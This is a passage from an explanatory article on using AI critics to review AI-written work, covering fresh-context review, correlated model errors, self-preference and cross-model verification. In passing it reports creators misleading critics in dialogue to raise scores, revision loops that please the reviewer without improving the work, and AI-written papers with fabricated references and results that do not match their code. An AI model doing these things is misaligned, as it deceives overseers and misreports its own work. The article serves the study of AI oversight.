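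4. Return the findings to the creator, or to a person who decides which ones to act on.

Song's Cross-Context Review prompts the critic to check whether the work has factual errors, contradicts itself, would cause problems in a real environment, contains anything a reader could misunderstand, or leaves anything out. The critic must give a location and reasons for each finding. Song estimates that such a review takes about 5,000 tokens, while the session that produced the work typically takes more than 50,000. The review takes far more tokens if the critic has to open every source again, as the graders in Anthropic's Outcomes do.

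A new session is less useful if the creator writes the message that introduces the draft. A message such as "Here is the finished brief, with all figures checked" would give the critic the creator's opinion along with the work. Yang, Li and Li (2026), in *ARIS*, describe an open-source system for automated machine-learning research that requires the creator to give the critic only the file paths and the purpose of the review. The critic then opens the files itself. They argue that if the creator summarised the work first, the critic would be judging the creator's framing. They also warn that creators will mislead a critic in dialogue to raise their scores quickly.

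A critic's findings can also change when another agent relays them. *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing assistant in which a lead agent drafts a document with a person and can call on a separate critic. The critic's review appears in the chat as a quoted block, so the person can read it directly instead of relying on the lead agent's account.

### What else to give the critic

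The critic may need more than the draft, but anything added can also mislead it.

| Material | Use in reviewing the market brief | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | Reveals that the price comparison is missing | The critic ticks off the requested topics and looks no further |
| The cited sources | Reveal that the trade association's report has no forecast | Reading them takes time and tokens |
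| The creator's calculations | Help trace the total and the exchange rate | The critic accepts a mistake that the calculations repeat |
| The creator's summary | Adds little to the draft | The critic adopts the creator's view of the work |

The hardest choice is whether to give the critic the original request. The critic needs it to notice that a requested comparison is missing, but may then check only whether the work covers each requested topic. A brief with sections on the market, the outlook, registration and prices would pass even if its total were ten times too small.

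In Amar and colleagues' system, the critic reads the current document and a short statement of the writing goal, covering matters such as the topic, audience and constraints. It can open the sources to check cited lines, but it doesn't see the chat or session log. This gives it most of the request without the creator's reasoning. However, another model component writes and updates the goal, and the critic can't enforce a requirement that the goal omits. In one example, the draft had left out five of ten sources, and the author asked in the chat for all of them. That request would reach the critic only if the goal were updated to include it. The lead agent can also send the critic a one-sentence hint about which audience or angle to consider, which gives the creator some influence over the review.

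It's safer to give the reviewer the user's own instructions, including any added partway through the work. They may reveal what the user hopes to hear, but no model has decided which requirements to leave out.

Amar and colleagues tested their system with 14 writers, who found it more engaging than an ordinary chat assistant. The ordinary assistant lacked several other features besides the critic, so the study can't show whether the critic helped.

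Yang and colleagues instead vary how many files the critic can open. At the lowest of three levels, it reads only the manuscript. At the next, it also reads supporting material such as result files. At the highest, it can inspect the whole project, including the code. In one of their audits, a critic with the highest level of access and no earlier context compares every number in a paper with the raw results and settings. More access lets the critic check more claims, but it may also expose confidential code to an outside provider.

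A developer can avoid much of the dilemma over whether to show the critic the request by splitting the review between two sessions. One session gets the request and the draft, and lists the passage that meets each requirement. The other gets the draft and the sources, and looks for errors without seeing the request. This arrangement is untested and requires an extra review, but neither critic has to do both jobs.

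### The Cross-Context Review experiment

Song compared fresh-context review with three alternatives on the 30 pieces of work with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces in Korean, then planted the errors in separate sessions. Each piece had one planted error for each question in the review prompt. For example, one error made a program that counts working days include Saturdays.

Claude then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. The table shows F1 for each run and the average.

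| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New session, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| New session, work and request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

Only the second review in the same conversation differed reliably from the fresh review of the work alone (*p* = 0.011 after correction for multiple comparisons). The fresh review made fewer false findings than a single review in the same conversation (precision of 31.5% against 26.2%), but it also found slightly fewer of the planted errors (recall of 27.1% against 28.3%).

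The first version of Song's report made a much stronger claim, that the fresh critic had an advantage over all three alternatives. It tested only run 1, in which the fresh critic was far ahead. A single review in the same conversation did best in run 2, and the new session with the request did best in run 3.

Song also excluded run 3 of the single same-conversation review when he rechecked the records. In that run, 92% of the finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files, and he couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. The run had scored only 19.4%, so excluding it raises the condition's average from 24.5% to 27.1% and reduces the fresh critic's lead from 4.1 points to 1.5. The other records from these four conditions have no raw model output either, so Song describes them as unverified.

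Even the one reliable difference is hard to interpret. The prompt for the second review in the same conversation told Claude to focus especially on parts it hadn't pointed out before, and the score appears to cover only that second set of findings. A critic that followed the instruction would skip the errors it had already found and get a lower score. A fairer test counts everything that two reviews find. In run 1, the first and second reviews in the same conversation together matched 53 of the 150 errors. Two fresh reviews together matched between 45 and 64, depending on which runs are combined. These figures don't show a clear advantage for doing the second review in a new session.

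The experiment also can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the request, because the best-scoring critic saw neither. Two other critics saw the request, one in a new session and one in the original conversation, and the latter scored higher, 27.1% against 23.8%. If anything, the averages suggest that the request lowered the score and the conversation did no harm, but the differences are too small and variable to rely on.

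In a later experiment on the same pieces, Song withheld the request from three models from other developers. Their F1 scores changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points, and he didn't test whether the changes were statistically significant. His proposed explanation is that a critic with no requirements to tick off has to judge the work on its merits. The planted errors may also have made the request less useful than it would be in practice. Song recorded a location in the work for every error, including omissions, so some omissions may have left a visible gap, unlike the missing price comparison. Even so, the fresh critic without the request found only 19% of the omissions, compared with 48% of the factual errors.

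The scoring adds more uncertainty because a program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. A match required two points, and the program gave three to any finding on the same line as a planted error. If that line contained a wrong formula, a complaint about a variable's name there could earn credit for finding it.

Language may have affected the scores too. In run 1, 20 of the 30 fresh reviews were in English, while the reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean. Claude may reason better in English, which would raise the fresh critic's scores. But the matching program looked for keywords from the Korean error descriptions, which would lower them. Song is the only author of all these reports, and none has been peer reviewed.

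Song also used the method on his own paper. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, including contradictions between the abstract and the tables. Another, focused on the references, found that 7 of the 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names. The final paper still included claims that held in only one of three runs. A critic needs the results of every run to notice that problem. In their audit, Yang and colleagues give the critic the raw results and tell it to look for papers that report only their best run.

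### Why the effect was so small

Khullar and colleagues measured a large self-attribution bias, but Song's fresh critic led by only 1.5 points. Both results may be right, because the experiments differ in several ways.

Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating or a decision, whereas Song asked for a list of faults. A lenient critic can list a fault and still approve the work, as Rajasekaran's early critic did. Song's score wouldn't reflect this leniency, because a critic gets full credit for finding a critical error even if it labels the error as minor.

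The source of the errors also matters, because self-attribution bias is strongest when a model judges something it has just produced. The errors in Song's study came from separate sessions, so the critic in the original conversation hadn't made them and had no earlier reasoning that supported them. It may even have had an advantage, since the conversation could still contain the text from before the errors were added.

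Khullar and colleagues also kept the work identical and changed mainly where it appeared, whereas Song's main comparison changed both the conversation and whether the critic could see the request. Song's fresh critic may therefore have lost useful information, such as the purpose of a function or the intended audience of a talk. That loss could have partly cancelled any benefit from leaving the conversation.

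Song's experiment was also so small that it could easily have missed a real difference of 2 points. The fresh critic's F1 fell from 37.2% in run 1 to 23.7% in run 3 under the same condition, a drop nine times as large as the lead in question. In Song's later experiment on repeated reviews, which used the same 30 pieces, the 95% confidence interval for the main comparison extended about 3 points either side of the estimate.

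Song's study is less likely to have missed a large change in which faults the critic noticed. Song measured the overlap between two reviews of the same piece as the share of their combined findings that appeared in both. A fresh review and a same-conversation review shared 59.9%, two fresh reviews 52.2%, and two same-conversation reviews 61.8%. If seeing the conversation had kept the critic from noticing particular errors, the fresh review should have found a noticeably different set from the same-conversation review.

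There doesn't seem to be an independent replication yet. Yang and colleagues outline a suitable experiment as future work. It would use at least 12 draft research papers to compare a model that criticises its own work with a separate agent running the same model, and with other models. Each method would get the same amount of computing. Three people would rate the results without knowing which method had produced them. The experiment would measure the share of problems found, the rate of false findings and the quality of the revised paper.

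So far, the case for a fresh context is strongest when the critic decides whether a draft passes, because Khullar and colleagues measured that kind of judgement directly. It is weaker when the critic only lists faults for someone else to assess.

### A new critic each round, or one that remembers

If the loop has several rounds, the developer must also decide what later critics know about earlier rounds. ARIS supports two policies. Under the fresh policy, each round starts in a new session with no earlier context, to prevent confirmation bias. Under the cross-round policy, the critic remembers its previous reviews and checks whether the creator has fixed the problems they raised. Yang and colleagues require the fresh policy for their audit of a paper's claims and for the loop that improves a finished manuscript. They use the cross-round policy only when confirming repairs matters more than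 the critic's independence.

A critic that remembers earlier rounds may stick to its earlier judgements. If it accepted the market brief's growth rate in the first round, it may not check that figure again in the second. It may also consider the brief finished once its own complaints are resolved, even if the revision made something else worse.

A new critic has no earlier verdict to protect, but it can't confirm that the creator fixed the old faults because it doesn't know what they were. Nor can it infer this from its own findings. Two fresh reviews in Song's experiment shared 52.2% of their combined findings. If the reviews were equally long, each contained about 69% of the other's findings:

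2 × 0.522 / (1 + 0.522) ≈ 0.69

So about three in ten findings would disappear from the next review even if nobody changed the draft. A creator could ignore a serious finding and still pass because the next critic didn't mention it. A new critic may also repeat a false finding that the creator has already rejected for good reason, so the creator has to reject it again every round.

By default, ARIS's loop ends when the score exceeds 6 out of 10 and the creator has resolved every critical finding, or after four rounds. A critic that starts in a fresh context can't check whether earlier findings were resolved, so someone with access to those findings has to.

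The workflow can get the benefits of both policies by keeping the findings in a file. One session receives the new draft and the old findings, with their evidence, and reports only whether the creator has fixed each one. For the wrong total in the market brief, this session would repeat the multiplication and check other figures that depend on the result. A different session reviews the whole new draft without seeing the old findings.

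Passing on the whole earlier exchange is riskier because it can draw the critic's attention away from the work, as it did in Song's experiment on repeated reviews. In one pilot case, three of the second critic's four new findings were about the author's answers. Telling critics to use the answers just for reference lowered false findings only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. Song recommends giving a later critic a structured summary of the earlier findings instead.

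The main experiment also compared an informed second critic with a fresh one, though nobody revised the work between reviews. The figures combine both rounds.

| Per piece of work | Second critic saw questions and answers | Second critic started fresh |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planted errors found | 3.03 | 3.10 |
| False findings | 8.47 | 9.70 |
| Repeated findings | 3.70 | 5.60 |
| F1 | 30.3% | 26.3% |

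Song concludes that in any second round, the critic should know about the first. But much of the fresh critic's lower score comes from repeated findings. Without them, its precision would be about 24%, close to the informed critic's 26%. A program could merge the repeats before the creator saw them, so they matter little in practice. Song also ran the fresh critic only once per piece, but ran the informed critic three times.

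The evidence from ARIS itself comes from one documented run on one paper. Over about eight hours, the system completed four rounds, launched more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims. The critic's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of 10. Yang and colleagues don't generalise from this run, and they warn that a loop can fit a paper to the critic's preferences without improving the science. Starting a fresh session each round doesn't prevent that, because the model has the same preferences in every session.

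## What the same model misses twice

A critic in a fresh session runs on the same weights as the creator, so it approves the market brief's false claim that the bikes need no registration. If the client's lawyer corrects the claim, the critic may report the correction as an error, and the creator, which is prone to the same mistake, may put the false claim back.

A creator and critic that use the same model share its knowledge gaps and stylistic biases as well as its false beliefs. If a purchase subsidy for cargo bikes ended after the model's training cutoff, neither session will have the information to question a sales forecast that assumes the subsidy still exists. If the model is biased toward a certain style of opening paragraph, the creator will write one and the critic will rate it highly.

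Two sessions of one model can approve the same fault because both lack the knowledge to recognize it, which an outside source can fix. They can also approve it because of self-preference, the tendency to score the model's own kind of output above comparable work, which a different judge may fix. Or the fault may simply be hard to spot, such as a contradiction between page 2 and a footnote on page 40. Reviewers with entirely different training would miss it too, so catching it needs better tools or a more careful search.

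### The chance that both reviewers miss a fault

Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of faults that two reviewers miss, and let *c* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the reviewers miss exactly the same faults. The share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *c* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the share both reviewers would miss if their misses were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. If each reviewer misses 40%, the first term is 16% and the square root is 24%.

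| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second finds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 15% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

In every row, the second reviewer finds 60% of all the faults, so testing that reviewer alone would give the same result each time. The rows differ in how many faults it finds that the first reviewer missed.

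Song's experiment gives a rough idea of the overlap between sessions of one model. Two independent reviews with the average recall of his fresh sessions would together find about 70 of the 150 planted errors, but his pairs found only 45 to 64.

Some of that overlap would exist even if the sessions had nothing in common. Suppose half of the faults are easy, so that any reviewer misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that any reviewer misses 70%. Each reviewer misses 40% overall. Even if the reviewers are independent on every single fault, both miss

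½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.7² = 25%

and the correlation is about 0.38. A correlation is therefore not enough to show that two reviewers share a blind spot.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a vote decides between the outputs. The method relies on the assumption that these programs will fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 versions written from the same specification. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, reports that each version went through a million automated tests and that many failed in the same way on the same inputs.

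*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) adds that the programmers came from two universities and that the individual versions were extremely reliable. Even so, more than one version failed on the same input too often for the failures to be independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the one problem they had set.

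Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stresses that the experiment examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Extra versions can still be useful, but the result means that multiplying their failure rates will overestimate the benefit.

The idea has new followers because language models have made programs easy to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started generating many versions from one specification. Separate sessions of one model lack the varied educations and habits of the 27 programmers, so there is less reason to expect the versions they write to fail independently.

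### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face and Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
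| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Same wrong answer if models picked at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company agreed on their errors more than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, after adjusting for other characteristics. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies. Twenty models that rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions showed a similar pattern.

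The random baseline makes these figures look somewhat more dramatic than they are. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, and even models that had nothing in common would tend to choose those options. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it can't be used as *c* in the formula above.

In another test, closer to a critic's job, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the other models. This judge gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It also marked down right answers to questions it had got wrong. A critic that made these errors in a revision loop would miss some faults and report others that weren't there.

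Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, let the judges read free-text answers and decide for themselves whether each was right, without a reference answer. Nine judges marked 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Their measure, called CAPA, is

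(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA uses the probabilities that the models give to each option and adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how accurate the models are. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions would give the same answer about 81.3% of the time. If two models with that accuracy actually agree 90% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.46.

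Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could reflect quality, since a good judge tends to be similar to other good models and is right to score them highly. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

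Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. They see this as a safety concern, because people may rely more on AI reviewers just as models' mistakes become harder for humans to find. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

### Newer models and unsettled causes

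Two studies from 2026 convert these correlations into an effective number of independent judges. With *n* judges and an average correlation of *c* between their errors, the number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges.

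Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. However, he measured difficulty by how much the people disagreed, and an item could be easy for people but hard for every model. The judges also chose "contradiction" far too often, which accounts for half of the mistakes on the items that all nine got wrong. They may have made those mistakes more because they interpret the label the same way than because they failed to understand the sentences.

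Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better on 400 pairs with known preferences. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The joint-miss formula gives nearly the same ratio. With an error rate of 8%, two judges would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on 4.8% if the correlation were 0.56, which is 7.4 times as many.

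Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlations between frontier models, which moved from 0.465 to 0.467. This is weaker evidence for a shared blind spot than it appears, because Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the errors of small open-weight models. Those errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier models' errors, so this measure of difficulty can't explain much of the frontier models' overlap.

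Wrong labels could also make accurate judges' errors look highly correlated. Suppose three judges make independent errors and are each right 96% of the time, but 4% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. When a label is wrong, the judges will usually agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. They would appear about 92% accurate, with a correlation of 0.46 between their apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely affected the correlation among the open-weight judges, but that is because those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't identify the cause of the overlap between frontier models.

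Another recent comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), was similarly inconclusive. It compared language models with commercial "decision models" from two vendors. Even when set to high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the decision models. Possible explanations include shared training, overly literal reading, a reluctance to award top marks, unstated conventions in the rubric and disagreement among the human raters, but the data couldn't separate them.

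None of these experiments measures the correlation between two fresh sessions of one frontier model reviewing a long document. Because the sessions use identical weights, their correlation should be at least as high as that between different models, unless chance variation in the answers lowers it. Hossain and colleagues found limited evidence that this may not always hold when they gave five small models the same comparisons in two prompt formats. On one dataset, pairs from the same model had a correlation 0.19 higher than pairs from different models, but on another it was 0.08 lower. A weak judge may make so many erratic errors that its answers barely reflect its stable beliefs.

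### Planted errors and the creator's own

A developer who wants to know how many faults will survive needs the critic's miss rate on errors that the creator made without being asked to. The miss rate on planted errors can be much lower. Suppose that creator and critic each get a share *e* of factual statements wrong, with correlation *c*. Dividing the joint-miss formula by *e* gives the chance that the critic is wrong about a statement that the creator got wrong:

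*e* + *c*(1 − *e*)

If the creator and critic are each wrong about 10% of statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the critic would miss 55% of the creator's false statements, because these are concentrated on subjects where the critic is also weak. A test with randomly planted errors would suggest that the critic misses only about 10%, because those errors would fall mostly on subjects it understands.

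The problem gets worse if the same model plants the errors, as in Song's experiment and for one of the two reviewers in Alharbi's. A model can only plant errors that it recognises as errors. If the model behind the market brief were asked to insert a false statement about registration, it would write that the bikes must be registered, which is true. A new session would object to that sentence, and the test would count the objection as a success.

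Not all of a creator's errors are like this. The €12 million total was a slip, and a new session that repeats the multiplication will probably get it right, so *c* is close to 0 for that error but close to 1 for the registration rule. An overall miss rate hides this difference, so a tester who plants many arithmetic errors and few false beliefs will make the critic look better than it is. A tester can also make the critic look worse than it is by planting errors that are subtler than the creator's usual mistakes.

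The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues avoid the problem because the models made the errors themselves. The small models in Tsui's work also made their own errors. For a market brief, the equivalent is to have an expert check some real drafts. This costs more than planting errors, and the expert will still miss some faults.

### When a model prefers its own work

Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models favour their own outputs when judging. Goel and colleagues describe their result as a generalisation of that finding. Unlike self-attribution bias, self-preference can appear in a fresh context even when nobody tells the model who wrote the text.

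A model that rates its own work above other models' work isn't always biased. If its briefs are better, a fair judge would also rate them higher. To detect bias, a tester needs an independent measure of quality or, failing that, several judges who all score the same work.

The study of AI-written research papers includes such scores. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each review all 117 papers, including the ones it had written, and score them from 0 to 10. The reviewers had access to the code and logs behind each paper.

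| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Kimi Code scored papers about 2.8 points higher than Codex did on average, and it gave its own papers the lowest of its three scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the differences come mostly from how severe each reviewer is in general, and much less from favouritism.

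Their table is consistent with some favouritism. The agents gave their own papers an average of 4.5 and the others' papers an average of 4.0. Each agent appears once as reviewer and once as author among the self-reviews, so differences in severity and paper quality cancel out. The remaining bonus for an agent's own work is about half a point, less than a fifth of the gap between the strictest and most lenient reviewers. With only three agents, this is a rough estimate.

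Codex accounts for most of the self-preference. It was the only agent to rank its own papers first, while the other two preferred Claude Code's. It may have had good reason, because when the researchers checked the papers by hand, only 5% of Codex's had results or settings that didn't match the code and logs, compared with 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Codex's papers also had the fewest fabricated references. However, many of them were narrow pilot studies, and the reviewers rated Claude Code's higher for novelty and significance. An agent that cares most about accuracy will tend to write papers like Codex's and will also prefer them as a reviewer, so the scores alone can't show whether Codex was applying a sound standard or favoring its own habits.

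In a loop with a pass mark, the critic's severity matters more. With a threshold of 5, Kimi Code would pass the average paper from each of the three agents, including its own unreliable ones, while Codex would reject all three. A developer who sees a model pass its own work too easily should check whether it is as lenient with other models' work.

Models from different companies also share preferences that human experts don't. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used agents based on GPT and Claude models to review 60 conference submissions. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores are noisy, which lowers their correlation with anything. The AI reviewers also reused stock questions. Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers included the phrase "how does the method handle".

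Baumann and colleagues then gave a language model each paper with its AI review and asked for a rewrite, in effect one round of a revision loop. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, although the rewrites changed the style and not the science. A developer who watched only the scores would have thought the papers were improving.

### What a second approval is worth

Two critics can find mostly the same faults while many others remain. A standard estimate of the total, borrowed from wildlife counts, multiplies the two critics' counts and divides by the number of faults both found. Suppose a long report has 100 faults and each critic finds 60. If the critics are independent, they have 36 in common, and the estimate is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, the correct total.

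The more alike two critics are, the more complete their work appears. Suppose a draft has 100 faults and each critic finds 60. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they find 48 of the same faults, and the total estimated from that overlap falls from 100 to 75. Together they have found 72, so only three faults seem to remain when there are actually 28.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse what happens when a similar pair of critics keeps approving one answer. Their system checks labels in training data, such as which of two responses is better, but the argument also applies to a single claim in a report. When the critics approve a claim, it may be right, or they may share a bias that favours the error.

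In the model, a reviewer with no active bias approves a right claim with probability σ(*w*) and a wrong one with probability σ(−*w*), where *w* measures how well the reviewer can tell them apart and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A bias in the claim's favour adds *d* to the input of σ, so the reviewer approves a wrong claim with probability σ(*d* − *w*). If *d* equals 2*w*, the reviewer approves a wrong claim helped by the bias exactly as often as a right claim without it, so no number of further reviews can separate the two.

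Suppose that reviewers without the bias approve 80% of right claims and 20% of wrong ones. Before any review, the registration rule has a 70% chance of being right, and there is a 20% chance that the reviewers share a bias in its favour. Eight of ten reviews then approve it. A program that treats the reviews as independent would now be 99.99% sure that the rule is right. A program that allows for the bias, with *d* equal to 2*w*, would be about 90% sure. If reviewers went on approving it eight times out of ten, its confidence would settle at

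0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90%

and more reviews would not raise it. The first program does worse with every review if the rule is in fact wrong and the bias is strong enough for a reviewer to approve it more than half the time. Yang, Liwang and colleagues prove that its confidence in the false rule then approaches 100%.

These mathematical results assume that the program knows how likely and how strong the bias is, which a developer seldom knows. In the simulations, tracking how correctness and bias depend on each other, rather than estimating them separately, reduced the combined penalty for errors and checks by only 4.65% on average. The argument for distrusting repeated approvals holds regardless of that gain, because it applies whenever two explanations predict the same verdicts.

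JABER tries to get around the bias by switching to a check that the bias affects differently. It can ask for a new answer instead of another opinion on the existing one. This would help if a reviewer had approved the €12 million total because it looked plausible, since a session that multiplies the figures itself wouldn't see that total. It wouldn't help with the registration rule, because a session asked for the rule would produce the same false one. To check the rule, the critic has to open the transport authority's page.

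## Using a different model as the critic

A model from another developer may have learned the market brief's registration rule correctly, and would then catch an error that every session of the creator's model is likely to miss. But it may also be a better or worse critic in general, and most tests of cross-model review can't separate the effect of that difference in skill from the effect of the two models making different errors.

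### Same model, same family, another family

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, researchers at New York University tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as both solvers and verifiers. The nine sets of problems ranged from Sudoku and school maths to general knowledge and graduate-level science. The verifier received a problem and an answer, presented as a student's work, and reasoned step by step before calling the answer correct or incorrect. Even a model checking its own answer therefore saw it in a fresh context.

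The researchers wanted to know how much a solver would improve if it kept producing new answers until the verifier accepted one. With unlimited attempts, its accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, which here means the share of approved answers that are right. They therefore define

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Let *a* be the solver's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier approves, and *w* the share of wrong answers that it approves. Precision is then

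*at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

If a solver is right 60% of the time and the verifier approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, 82% of the approved answers are right. This figure is the verifier's precision, and it is 22 points higher than the solver's accuracy. If the verifier approves 60% of wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 9 points. The verifier's accuracy can be misleading, because a verifier that approves everything is 90% accurate on a solver that is right 90% of the time, but adds nothing.

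Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from a verifier from the same family, and most from one from another family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to approve those from other families. Even when the verifier and solver came from different families, the verifier accepted more wrong answers if its own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

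After reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length, the Qwen models gained less from checking their own answers and became better at checking answers from other model families. One likely reason is that models with this training already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

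Verifiers helped most with maths and logic puzzles, and less where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, as with the registration rule.

These averages partly reflect how strong the solver is, as well as whether the verifier is a different model. A strong model checking its own work is checking a strong solver, whereas many of the solvers it checks from other families are small and weak. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one that is right half the time can gain up to 50. A strong solver's errors are also likely to be harder to spot. Both effects would make self-checking look worse even if the verifier had no bias towards its own reasoning.

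The experiment may have understated the benefit of using a truly different model, because some of its "cross-family" pairs were closely related. The researchers counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although both come from Alibaba, and their DeepSeek models were Qwen models that DeepSeek had retrained. The experiment also tested only whether to accept an answer or try again, and no solver revised its work using the verifier's comments.

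### Four critics on the same work

Song tested cross-model review on longer work, using the 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for his earlier experiment. He kept the 360 Claude reviews and added 540 by three outside models, for a total of 900 sessions in ten conditions. Each outside model reviewed every piece three times with the original request and three times without it. The table compares them with Claude in a new session. (The other two conditions were Claude's reviews in the original conversation.)

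| Critic | F1, work only | F1, work and request | Recall, work only | Recall, work and request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% | 39.8% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% | 29.3% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 28.6% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% | 23.9% | 20.0% |

The best outside critic, GPT-5.4 with the request, reached 32.3%, which was not reliably better than the 28.6% for Claude's best review. Only GPT-5.4 saw the request in that comparison. When both models saw only the work, the difference was 3.5 points, which was also not significant. When both saw the request, the difference was 8.5 points, but Song did not test it for significance and compared each condition only with Claude's review of the work alone.

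Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model, was no better a critic than Claude despite coming from another developer. The best GPT-5.4 condition and the worst Flash condition differed by 8.3 points, while Claude's fresh review and its single review in the original conversation differed by only 1.5. This suggests that the critic's ability matters more than its independence, but the evidence is weak because the 8.3-point gap would not be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

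The averages also hide a reversal between types of work. These are the F1 scores of critics that saw only the work:

| Critic | Programs | Tutorials | Scripts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% |

On tutorials, all six outside conditions scored higher than all four Claude conditions. Model strength doesn't easily explain why even Flash did better than Claude there, so this result is the experiment's best sign that a different model finds different faults. A market brief is closer to a tutorial than to a program. But there were only ten pieces of each type, and Song gives no margins of error for these scores. He suggests, but didn't test, that Claude did well on programs because they followed its own coding habits.

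### One review of each kind

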